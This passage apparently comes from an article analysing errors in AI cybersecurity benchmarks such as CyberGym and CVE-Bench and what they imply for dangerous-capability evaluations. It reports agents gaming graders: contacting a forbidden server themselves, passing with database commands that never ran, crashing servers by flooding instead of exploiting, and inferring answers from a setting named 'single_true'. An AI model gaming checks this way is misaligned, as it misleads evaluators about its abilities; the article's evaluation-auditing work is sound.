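The description still comes from a commit message, and the grader still depends on the repair being complete. If someone has linked a crash to the wrong commit, the agent gets a description of the wrong flaw. Wang and colleagues had experts check 150 of the descriptions they kept, and 96% had enough detail to locate the flaw. But a detailed description can still be about a different flaw from the one that caused the saved crash.

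### Scores rose from about 20% to over 80% in a year

The best result in the original paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a random subset of 300 tasks. On the full set, Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 17.9%.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported CyberGym scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. Newer models could probably score higher, since OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that model scoring 100% on ExploitBench, a different security test.

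### What the contamination check could miss

Wang and colleagues divided the tasks by whether each vulnerability became public before or after a model's training cutoff. They did this for the four models that had more than 50 tasks from after their cutoff.

| Model | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) |
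| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited effect. The saved inputs were about equally long in both groups, so the later tasks don't seem to have been much easier or harder.

But 88 tasks are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. With 11 successes in 88 tasks, the 95% interval is about 7% to 21%. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true success rate on unseen tasks was 7%, its 11.9% on the older tasks was inflated by about 5 points, or two thirds. An interval for the difference between the two groups also allows for inflation of up to about 5 points.

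GPT-4.1's success rate was 42% lower, in relative terms, on the later tasks than on the earlier ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1 percentage point higher on the later tasks to 7 points lower, so the result is compatible with either no contamination or a lot. The four models together solved 32 later tasks, compared with about 36 predicted from their success rates on the earlier tasks. This is weak evidence for or against contamination because the shortfall is small and the models share many of the later tasks.

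Wang and colleagues also argue that a model which had memorised the answers would have scored much higher than the models they tested. That was reasonable when the best score was about 20%, but it can't rule out memorisation in models that score over 80%. The cutoff test has general limits, and nobody can repeat it on the newest models with the existing tasks, because every vulnerability in CyberGym became public by 21 April 2025, long before those models' cutoffs.

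There is still some reason to expect less memorisation here than in a CTF, because the answer is a file with a median size of 259 bytes, often in a binary format, rather than a short flag in a write-up. Even if a model remembers an explanation of the flaw, it would have to build the file.

### Inconsistent materials in 338 tasks

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks. They defined each task's intended flaw as the one that caused the crash in the original report. They then checked whether the description and patch concerned that flaw, and whether the repaired version still contained it or any other flaw that fit the description.

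A language model, deepseek-flash, examined every task twice, using the same prompt and without seeing its earlier answer. Its two answers matched on 1,400 tasks, and human experts decided the other 107. In the final count, 338 tasks (22.4%) had inconsistent materials.

In the largest category, with 205 tasks, the repaired version still has a flaw that fits the description. In 178 of these, the developers fixed the flaw in one place but not everywhere. Half of the 178 have a bounds check that is missing or too weak. In the rest, the developers overlooked either a second copy of the faulty code or a parallel branch in the same function. In one such task, from the smart card library OpenSC, the fix corrected one loop, but a similar loop elsewhere in the same module kept the error until a later commit. In the remaining 27 tasks, the fix is complete, but the description is so broad that it also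 covers a separate flaw.

In another 110 tasks, the description and the patch agree but concern a different flaw from the one that caused the crash. One task for Perfetto, a performance-tracing tool, describes a script that handles a return value incorrectly, while the crash occurred in unrelated C++ code. Some of these errors come from crash records with the wrong commit attached. Misidentified fixes were also the main cause of wrong labels in Big-Vul and D2A, so running the code has reduced this problem but not eliminated it.

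The last 23 tasks have smaller problems. In 14, only the description is misleading, often because the developers' commit message named the wrong function. In the other 9, only the patch is wrong, which doesn't affect the main setting because neither the agent nor the grader uses the patch.

Wang and colleagues had found 18 incomplete repairs and replaced the repaired versions in those tasks. They checked only cases where an agent's input had crashed the repaired program. Ding and Wu read the code for every task and found signs of an incomplete repair in 217 tasks, including 39 of the tasks with a wrong description and patch.

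Most of these labels come from reading code rather than running it, and two rounds with the same model can repeat the same mistake. Human reviewers, who did not see the labels, therefore rechecked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the rounds had agreed. They overturned two labels, both false alarms among the 25 tasks checked from the largest category. They found no missed problems in 40 tasks that the model had passed as consistent. With a sample that small, up to 7.5% of such tasks, or about 85, could still have problems the audit missed.

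### Did the input trigger the intended flaw?

Even a task with consistent materials can accept the wrong input, because the vulnerable and repaired versions may differ by more than one fix. To see how often this happens, Ding and Wu examined a complete run by GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The model had one attempt of up to four hours at each task, without web-search tools, and had to choose one final input.

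GLM-5.3 passed 1,286 tasks (85.3%) under CyberGym's rule. Its input crashed both the vulnerable and patched versions in 149 tasks, and failed to crash the vulnerable version in the other 72.

Ding and Wu then compared each crash with the original. If the sanitizer reported the same type of error and the three project functions nearest the crash were the same, they assumed the flaw was the same. This settled 782 of the 1,286 passes. In 10 others, the program had stopped without a usable sanitizer report. For nearly all the remaining 494, they used deepseek-flash to judge from the crash reports and source code whether the underlying mistake was the same. This step had to consider the cause because one flaw can crash a program in several places, and two different flaws can crash it in the same function.

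Of the 1,286 passes, 1,187 involved the intended flaw, 89 involved a different one, and 10 lacked enough evidence to tell. Counting only the 1,187 gives a pass rate of 78.8%. If all 10 unclear cases were correct, the rate would be 79.4%.

| Task materials | Tasks | Passed CyberGym's rule | Passed with the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Repaired version still has a matching flaw | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
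| Description and patch concern another flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Only the patch is wrong | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| All | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

One of the 89 is a task for HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text using the data in font files. The original crash came from code that reads a particular kind of table in the font. GLM-5.3's font file doesn't contain that table. It crashes a different part of the library, which reads another section of the font and uses a number from it without checking the range. The repaired version also contains a separate fix for this second flaw, so it doesn't crash, and the agent gets full credit. The task's description and patch are fine. In total, 39 of the 89 come from tasks where the audit found nothing wrong with the materials.

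An agent has little chance to notice such a mistake because it can't test its input on the repaired version. CyberGym's standard instructions also tell it to stop as soon as it triggers a crash.

Ding and Wu acknowledge that nobody has independently checked these verdicts. The same model that labelled the materials also judged the crashes, and its error rate matters a lot because correct inputs far outnumber incorrect ones. Suppose it misjudged 10% of the inputs that hit the intended flaw and 10% of those that missed it. Its 89 "different flaw" verdicts would then correspond to only about 50 real misses, and the corrected pass rate would be about 81%. The automatic matches could have the opposite problem and count some misses as hits, because two flaws can produce the same error in the same functions. The 6.6-point drop is therefore a plausible estimate, but it could easily be a few points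 too large or too small.

The correction could also change how models rank. The three June 2026 scores are within 4 points of each other, so their order could change if one model triggers unintended flaws more often than another. The audit covers only GLM-5.3, so it can't be used to compare how often different models do this.

### Correct answers that fail

An incomplete repair can make the grader reject a correct input. In a task for rawspeed, a library that decodes camera images, the code could try to access a pixel beyond the end of a row. The developers added a check for red and blue pixels but forgot the green ones until a later commit. GLM-5.3's input crashed the vulnerable version at the recorded place. It also crashed the repaired version, apparently because of the unchecked green pixels, so it scored zero.

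The review found 20 inputs that triggered the intended flaw but failed because both versions crashed. If the repaired version was at fault in all 20 cases, the pass rate would be 80.1% rather than 78.8%. Ding and Wu didn't determine why the repaired versions crashed, so some of these inputs may have also triggered a second flaw.

The number of unfair rejections depends on what counts as the same flaw. In the 205 tasks where the repaired version still has a matching flaw, 58 of GLM-5.3's inputs (28%) were rejected because they crashed both versions, compared with 5% in tasks without inconsistencies. At most 20 of the 58 can have triggered the intended flaw, because the review found only 20 such inputs in the whole run. Either GLM-5.3 mostly triggered something else in these tasks, or the reviewer used a narrower definition of a flaw than the one used in the audit of the materials. If an unfixed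 copy of the faulty code counts as the same flaw, more of the 58 should have been accepted.

Wrong descriptions can also lower the score. In the 110 tasks where the description and patch concern a different flaw, GLM-5.3 failed to crash the vulnerable program 16% of the time, compared with 5% in tasks without inconsistencies. The agent may have been looking in the wrong place, although these tasks could also be harder for other reasons.

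GLM-5.3 triggered the intended flaw and passed on 86.3% of the 1,169 tasks with no known inconsistency, slightly above its uncorrected score of 85.3% on the full set. The credit it got for unintended flaws and the credit it lost to faulty tasks roughly cancelled out. So 85% may be a fair estimate of how often GLM-5.3 can reproduce a properly described vulnerability, but only by luck, and the errors might not cancel out for a different model.

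### Does a different real flaw count as inflation?

A developer who wants to test a repair needs an input that triggers that particular flaw. The input from the HarfBuzz example would mislead the developer, because it stops crashing the program when somebody fixes an unrelated mistake. If a CyberGym score is meant to measure how often a model can turn an advisory into a working test for the flaw it describes, the 89 passes that triggered a different flaw inflate the score.

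An attacker trying to break into a program that its owner hasn't updated can usually use any flaw that works, and GLM-5.3 found one in HarfBuzz that its instructions didn't mention. By this standard, CyberGym's rule is too strict, because it gives no credit for the 124 inputs that triggered a different flaw in the vulnerable version but also crashed the repaired version. GLM-5.3 caused a confirmed sanitizer crash in the vulnerable program in 1,420 of the 1,507 tasks, or 94.2%. The same run therefore scores 78.8% if only the intended flaw counts, 85.3% under CyberGym's rule, and 94.2% if any memory error counts.

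Some of the rejected inputs may be the most valuable. Wang and colleagues looked at 759 inputs that had crashed repaired versions in their own experiments. CyberGym had scored all of these as failures, but 35 still crashed the latest release of the program, and they led to nine zero-days.

But an unintended flaw may be much easier to find than the intended one, because an old version of a large program can contain many flaws that developers fixed later, and the agent only has to come across one. A high rate of crashes in old code doesn't show that a model could find flaws in a current version that has been through years of fuzzing. A crash also falls short of an attack, and CyberGym doesn't require the agent to gain control of the program.

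Ding and Wu suggest that a benchmark should state whether agents must reproduce the flaw behind the original crash or may reproduce any flaw that fits the description. In 28 of the 89 cases, the description and patch concerned a different flaw from the one that caused the crash. An agent that followed the description in those tasks may have done exactly what it was told, but confirming this would require checking its log.

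When measuring offensive ability, the unintended passes are a much smaller problem than flags copied from a website, because GLM-5.3 had to understand the program well enough to make it fail. The passes overstate its skill at reproducing known vulnerabilities, but they still reflect the closely related skill of finding ways to make a program fail.

### CVE-Bench accepted attacks that never happened

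This defence doesn't work for CVE-Bench, whose original version credited agents that hadn't exploited any flaw. In its 40 tasks, agents attack isolated copies of real web applications with known vulnerabilities. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe how they found and fixed errors in their checker.

In three tasks, the agent was supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The checker tested only whether anything had contacted the server. An agent using GPT-4o kept succeeding at one of these tasks, which was suspicious because the task was fairly complex and the model wasn't especially strong. The agent was contacting the server itself. The new version accepts only traffic from the application, and success rates fell by up to 10%.

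Nine other tasks required the agent to extract data from the application's database. The checker searched the database log for a certain command, but didn't check that the command had run or that the agent had obtained any data. Agents could therefore pass with a command that the database skipped. They now have to produce data from a specific part of the database, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

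Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether these maximum drops are percentage points or relative decreases. They can't be points on the full benchmark, because three of 40 tasks are worth only 7.5 points and nine are worth 22.5. If they are points on the affected tasks, the first error changed any agent's total score by less than 1 point, and the second by at most about 7.

The new version fixes several smaller errors. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and another had let agents open the administrator's page without a password. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the tasks' fixed secrets with new ones generated for each run, so a model can't output a secret it saw in training.

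Hamin and Edelman found a similar problem in the US government's logs for a test they list as "CVE-Bench (Internal)". In at least 4.8% of the logs, an agent succeeded by crashing the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, which floods the server, instead of exploiting the vulnerability. That is far above the rate they found for looked-up solutions on Cybench. Crashing a server can do real damage, so these runs show slightly more capability than the ones where an agent contacted the forbidden server itself. But the attack requires no knowledge of the vulnerability, so a score that includes such runs overstates the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities.

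## What the cases imply for dangerous-capability evaluations

Someone who has followed the cases so far might conclude that AI systems are less dangerous than their scores suggest. The argument would go like this:

1. Security benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do.
2. Developers and governments build dangerous-capability evaluations in the same way.
3. So those evaluations also overstate what AI systems can do, and anyone who relies on them will overestimate the danger.

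The argument fails for the strongest current models, although each of its premises is true of some tests. Many of the errors either don't affect those models or make their scores too low, and much of the evidence that these models are dangerous doesn't come from reused datasets.

### Do security benchmarks overstate ability?

The largest drops in score, such as VulRepair's from about 40% to about 10%, come from models that researchers trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. Leakage between the two parts can greatly inflate these models' scores. Researchers usually test a general model such as Claude or GPT without training it on the dataset, so this kind of leakage doesn't inflate its score.

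An AI system can score higher on an evaluation because of contamination or looked-up solutions. Lookups seem to add about 6 or 7 points on Cybench. Studies of contamination have given mixed results, and most were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Wrong labels often lower a general model's score, because the model hasn't learned the dataset's mistakes and is marked wrong when it judges mislabelled code correctly. Missing context can lower its score too. So the older datasets could easily understate a general model's ability.

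Leakage could return through the way developers train current models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on many automatically graded tasks. Past software crashes are a convenient source of these tasks and a common source of tests. CyberGym's tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, and Anthropic lists OSS-Fuzz among the sources for ExploitGym. A developer that trained a model on old OSS-Fuzz crashes and then tested it on either benchmark could repeat VulRepair's mistake on a larger scale. Outsiders can't check for this while the training data is secret.

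### Are dangerous-capability evaluations built the same way?

Some dangerous-capability evaluations use the same benchmarks as these cases. Anthropic has used Cybench and CyberGym. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI's system cards include results on 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 web applications and on a selection of tasks from NYU CTF Bench. OpenAI ran each of the CTF tasks 16 times and reported how often at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. This is more generous than counting single attempts, but attackers can also try more than once.

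Newer tests have better protection against copied answers. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and gives credit for up to 16 steps between triggering a crash and running arbitrary code. A program checks each step and replays the attack with the memory arranged differently, so an attack that relies on a leaked memory address fails. But all 41 vulnerabilities are public, so models may have seen them in training.

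GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it was worried about contamination, so it then built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that the model scored 39.0% on this version.

Contamination may explain part of this gap, but there are other possible reasons. Researchers already knew or strongly suspected that the original 41 vulnerabilities let an attacker run code, which may not be true of all 20 new ones. The two percentages may also measure different things, because ExploitBench can give partial credit, while OpenAI discusses the new set in terms of full code execution. With only 20 vulnerabilities, the 95% range around 39% is roughly 20–60%, so chance alone can't account for the difference.

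The 100% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra could exploit a new V8 flaw, but a large error in a score doesn't necessarily change the conclusion about danger. A score of 39% could be just as alarming, because many people take time to install updates, and an attacker who could quickly turn four in ten serious V8 flaws into working attacks would have plenty of targets. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an attack, which it couldn't have done by recalling published answers.

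### What a high or low score can establish

If a test's errors can only raise scores, each score is an upper limit on ability. A model that scores low on such a test is weak at the task, but a model that scores high may be strong or may have benefited from the errors. Inflation alone therefore weakens high scores as evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but not low scores as evidence that it lacks one.

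If errors can only lower an evaluation's scores, the scores are a lower bound on capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's evaluations this way because better prompting, more training or longer runs could reveal more capability. That description is correct only if nothing, such as a copied flag, has inflated the scores.

Most tests have both kinds of error. Suppose a test has *N* tasks, of which *b* are broken and impossible to pass. A model passes *S* tasks, up to *i* of them without using the skill under test. Its real success rate on the working tasks is then between

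(*S* − *i*) / (*N* − *b*) and *S* / (*N* − *b*)

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 20 of them broken, and a model passes 55, perhaps 10 of them by looking up the answer. Its real success rate on the 80 working tasks is between 45/80 and 55/80, or 56–69%. If the developer requires extra safeguards above 60%, the raw score of 55% would not trigger them, but the real rate could be above or below the threshold.

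ExploitGym may need a correction of this kind. Its creators told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow an attacker to run code, even with the usual protections switched off. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 42.4%. If OpenAI used the same settings, Astra's score was about 61–71% of the highest possible score.

Refusals also lower scores. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, and the company compares the results with an expert score of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI reports both numbers so that it doesn't underestimate the model.

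A limit on how long a model may work can also make an evaluation understate its capabilities. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated corporate network, the model was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens.

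A single obstacle can also hide a model's other abilities. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) industrial control range. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. A newer version of the same model was the first in AISI's tests to complete both ranges, and Epoch AI gives its success rate on Cooling Tower as 3 in 10.

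A low score is good evidence of safety only if the testers have checked that the tasks work, that the model tried, and that it had enough time. The usual complaint that benchmarks inflate scores draws attention away from these checks.

### Offense and defense

The harm done by a wrong score depends on what people use it for:

| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Offense | Needless restrictions | Unsafe release |
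| Defense | False reassurance | Useful tools left unused |

Needless restrictions do harm, much of it to defenders, who use the same skills as attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's safeguards block some harmless requests. It tries to limit the harm by letting everyone search source code for flaws, which mostly helps defenders, while blocking the same search in compiled programs. OpenAI likewise expected that, at launch, Astra's safeguards would hinder defenders more than it would like.

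Releasing an unsafe model is usually a worse mistake than restricting a safe one. A developer can relax a restriction later, but it can't undo attacks that a model has already made possible or recall a model whose weights it has published.

One run can deserve different scores for offense and defense, as with the unintended flaws in CyberGym. ExploitGym gives no credit for an attack through a flaw other than the intended one, so its scores may understate offensive ability.

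False reassurance gets less attention, partly because there are fewer tests of defense. Of the fifteen or so benchmarks that Epoch AI collected, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM explicitly tests defense, by having models write rules for detecting attacks. Endor Labs, which sells security software, tested whether Claude Fable 5 could repair vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. Fable 5 scored 59.8% for working code and 19.0% for secure code. A company that ran only its ordinary tests could therefore install many repairs that leave the flaw in place. Some of the failures may be due to Fable 5's cybersecurity blocks rather than a lack of skill.

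The British government has also started testing AI in its own cyber defense, and DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) gives the limits of artificial test environments as a reason.

If memorised answers inflate a model's score for finding flaws, its developer may restrict it needlessly, while a customer may trust its report that a program has no flaws when it has many. The developer's excess caution about offense does not make up for the customer's overconfidence in the model as a defensive tool.

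### What zero-days show

A model that finds a zero-day cannot remember or look up a CVE entry, patch or write-up for it, because none exists. The flaw may resemble a known one in another program, but recognising a familiar mistake in new code is the skill the evaluation is meant to measure.

There are now many reports of such finds. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that took effect when a browser opened a web page. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox, which is meant to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

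Most of these reports come from the developers, who choose which successes to publish. Airbus Protect (2026) objects that without an independent audit of the prompts and supporting software, nobody can tell how much of the work the model did and how much came from expert guidance. A list of successes also leaves out the number of attempts, their cost, and how many false reports people had to discard. One confirmed zero-day proves that the model and its set-up can find one, but not how often they would succeed or whether an older model could have done the same.

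The security company AISLE made that last point about Mythos Preview. It gave eight cheaper models hints and the relevant code for two of the published flaws. All eight recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully identified a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester (someone paid to test systems by breaking into them), argues that people read too much into this result. When another company, Semgrep, pointed several models to the right files and asked them only to find vulnerabilities, none found either flaw. Recognising a flaw in a short excerpt is much easier than finding it in a large program. AISLE also has a reason to play Mythos down, because it sells a competing AI tool.

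Repeated runs could close some of the gap between small and large models. LiveOverflow, a well-known hacker, found that small models can discover the same zero-days as large ones after several tries. According to the essay, however, he didn't count false positives. A small model that needs ten runs might also produce hundreds of false reports, which someone would have to read.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. But Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, and the essay attributes 271 of those to Mythos. The two results are compatible because curl is much simpler than a browser and several AI tools had already searched it, so there was less left to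 find. The Firefox figure counts only real flaws and leaves out any false reports.

Epoch AI separately weighs the evidence for finding flaws and for exploiting them. It combined its benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3–13 months. The index mostly measures exploitation. It includes the flawed benchmarks Cybench, CyberGym and CVE-Bench, but much of the jump came from newer tests such as ExploitBench and AISI's ranges. Also, errors that raise every model's score by a similar amount wouldn't put one model ahead of the others.

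The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. For 21 organisations, the number of serious new CVEs was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to secure software, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI suspects that Mythos's main advantages over older models are that it produces fewer false positives and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

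Anthropic's later results fit this view. In its internal OSS-Fuzz evaluation, a model gets an entry point into a patched program but no hint about where a flaw might be. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all caused at least a memory-safety crash in 79–80% of trials. They reached the top grade, control over what the program does next, 4, 13 and 17 times respectively. The models differ far more in exploiting flaws than in finding them, although every program was already known to have an input that crashes it.

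The sceptics are therefore right to question claims of a leap in AI systems' ability to find security flaws, but the published evidence for a leap in their ability to exploit flaws is much stronger.

### What the cyber ranges show

AISI's cyber ranges also provide evidence that doesn't depend on public vulnerability records. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

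Zero Energy is much harder. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a fictional company with separate systems for office work, administration and research. The protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. The model starts on one computer without a password for the company's systems. Its only instruction is to obtain the stored form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

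AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 12 for GPT-6 Astra, whose last run stopped after an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them, and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

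Neither leakage nor a published solution can explain this result, but the range had a misconfigured router that let the model disguise its connections as internal ones. The model could then reach protected machines directly, although the designers had intended it to break into the outer ones first. This counts as a dataset artifact even though the test has no dataset, and it made the task easier. It can't have been enough to solve the range, though, assuming that GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same router.

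Other conditions also favoured the models. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The company had no real employees and no cloud services, which most real organisations use. A real network could be easier to attack in some ways, since employees make mistakes and old systems accumulate. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes out of twelve show that it can reliably defeat this network, but not that it can defeat others.

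A separate test used real systems. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with the zero-days, these results make it very unlikely that Astra's reputation is due to dataset artifacts. They don't show how well it would perform against an alert security team.

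### How developers apply thresholds when benchmarks run out

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. This now happens quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites David Slater, co-founder of a company that uses AI to test security, who said the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

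Anthropic has responded by dropping tests. Mythos Preview scored 100% on the 35 Cybench tasks Anthropic ran, and according to *Section 3*, a digest of the Mythos Preview system card, the company no longer considered the benchmark informative enough. By September it had also retired CyberGym. In one of the replacements, Anthropic's Firefox test, the model tries to turn known crashes into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, so this test is already close to its limit.

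OpenAI replaced ExploitBench with newer vulnerabilities and retired saturated tests in other areas. It also dropped a biology test in which a model had to pick which of five designed proteins would work. The models weren't supposed to know there was exactly one right answer, but some versions worked it out from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the models' transcripts and couldn't have found it from the score alone.

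Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats a high score on a saturated test as proof of a dangerous ability, but they have responded to such scores differently. On a test of running manipulation campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range for Anthropic's higher tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. In biology, OpenAI's Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four tests. Two of those three tests may be saturated, but OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

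OpenAI was also cautious about Astra's hacking skills, announcing before it had finished testing that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards and gathered more evidence. This approach handles the asymmetry well because an inflated score may trigger a temporary restriction, but the final decision rests on better evidence, such as the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system.

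Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers partly because it had "yet to see novel offensive capability". How much that absence shows depends on whether the tests could have revealed such a capability. Three of the four capability tests that Anthropic reports in detail start from a known flaw. They measure how well the model can exploit that flaw but are less suited to showing whether it can invent new methods of attack. The extra blocks on offensive use reduce the harm if the classification is wrong.

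OpenAI and Anthropic also define their thresholds differently. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can build zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. Anthropic's higher tier requires a model to carry out whole operations, including adapting when defenders respond. A model could meet the first threshold but not the second, so the different classifications of Astra and Mythos 5.1 may reflect the companies' definitions as much as the models' abilities. Zero Energy could provide a common measure, but AISI has published results on it only for OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test other developers' models in the future.

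## Ways of building datasets that give trustworthy estimates

Dataset builders can prevent most of the errors described so far, but each precaution costs something, usually labour, test size or variety. Three projects supply most of the examples. BenchVul, the hand-checked test on which a Big-Vul detector did barely better than guessing, has 50 vulnerable functions and their fixes for each of 25 weakness types. These are the types that MITRE, the organisation behind the CWE list, ranks as most dangerous. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, collected 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems whose owners had paid rewards for reports of them. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, built 898 tasks in which an agent gets an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. (Zhang also led Cybench, and Wang led CyberGym.)

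### Run the code to confirm the labels

The most direct way to correct wrong labels is to run an attack on the program before and after the fix. If the attack works on the old version and fails on the new one, dataset builders don't have to guess from the commit message whether the commit fixed a vulnerability.

BountyBench includes Lunary, a platform for developing AI applications. In one version, a user could delete another user's project because the code never checked for permission, a kind of flaw that CyberGym can't test. Zhang and colleagues wrote an attack that deletes a project, a program that looks in the database to see whether the project is gone, and a patch that adds the missing check. The attack succeeds on the original version and fails on the patched one.

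Old software is hard to run, though, which limits how many tasks a benchmark can include. For its V8 tasks, ExploitGym started with 403 candidates that had a triggering input and a known fix, and kept only 185. Reports in bug bounty programmes often leave out steps, and the BountyBench team had to install each system, start its servers and fill its databases before it could reproduce anything. The best agent exploited 27 of BountyBench's 40 flaws (67.5%), but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval is about 52–80%.

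The flaws that survive this process may also be unrepresentative. Some of ExploitGym's flaws came without a triggering input, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one and the researchers checked it by hand. Flaws that Claude couldn't trigger were left out, which biases this part of the test towards flaws that AI models can handle.

A successful run proves that a flaw exists, but the audit of CyberGym showed that the task may describe the wrong one, so someone still has to read the materials.

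### Check a sample by hand and publish the error rate

Almost any team can check a few hundred examples, though few can rebuild thousands of old programs. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, the paper that introduced BenchVul, one researcher reviewed every pair of functions. Seven others then rechecked 275 pairs and judged 253 correct, or 92% (95% confidence interval: about 88–95%).

Readers can use a published error rate to judge how much the labels could distort a score. Even if every error in BenchVul were a safe function labelled vulnerable, a perfect detector would still score about 96%, because only one of the two functions in each faulty pair would be mislabelled. The conflicting audits of Devign showed that an error rate means little without the rules the reviewers followed, so builders should also publish those rules, the sample and the verdicts.

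There is some evidence that training on better labels produces better detectors. The BenchVul team trained UniXcoder on several datasets and tested it on BenchVul, where guessing would get 50%. (VulnPatchPairs and CleanVul are two more collections of vulnerable functions and their fixes.)

| Training data | Labels judged correct | Accuracy on BenchVul | Accuracy on its C and C++ functions |
|---|---|---|---|
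| Big-Vul | 25% | 52% | 55% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | 52% | 52% |
| CVEfixes | 52% | 61% | 62% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 62% | 70% |
| PrimeVul | 86% | 64% | 71% |
| CleanVul | 91% | 69% | 67% |

These datasets also differ in size, programming languages and types of weakness, so labels may not explain the whole trend. In a second comparison, which kept the sources the same, UniXcoder got 65% after training on all the public datasets combined, with duplicates removed, and 77% after training on the 38,863 pairs that remained once AI agents had filtered that material. But the filter favoured flaws that a reader can see within one function, and BenchVul includes only such flaws, so part of the gain may come from making the training data more like the test.

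That requirement shows how strict filtering favours simple vulnerabilities. BenchVul would exclude the TensorFlow Lite division by zero and other context-dependent flaws, which are much of what security reviewers deal with. PrimeVul's labelling rules have a similar effect because they favour fixes that change a single function. Dataset builders can't avoid this trade-off entirely, but they can report what the filters removed and test the harder cases separately.

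### Keep related examples on the same side of the split

Removing copies has the strongest evidence behind it of all these practices, because it greatly reduced both LineVul's score on D2A and VulRepair's accuracy.

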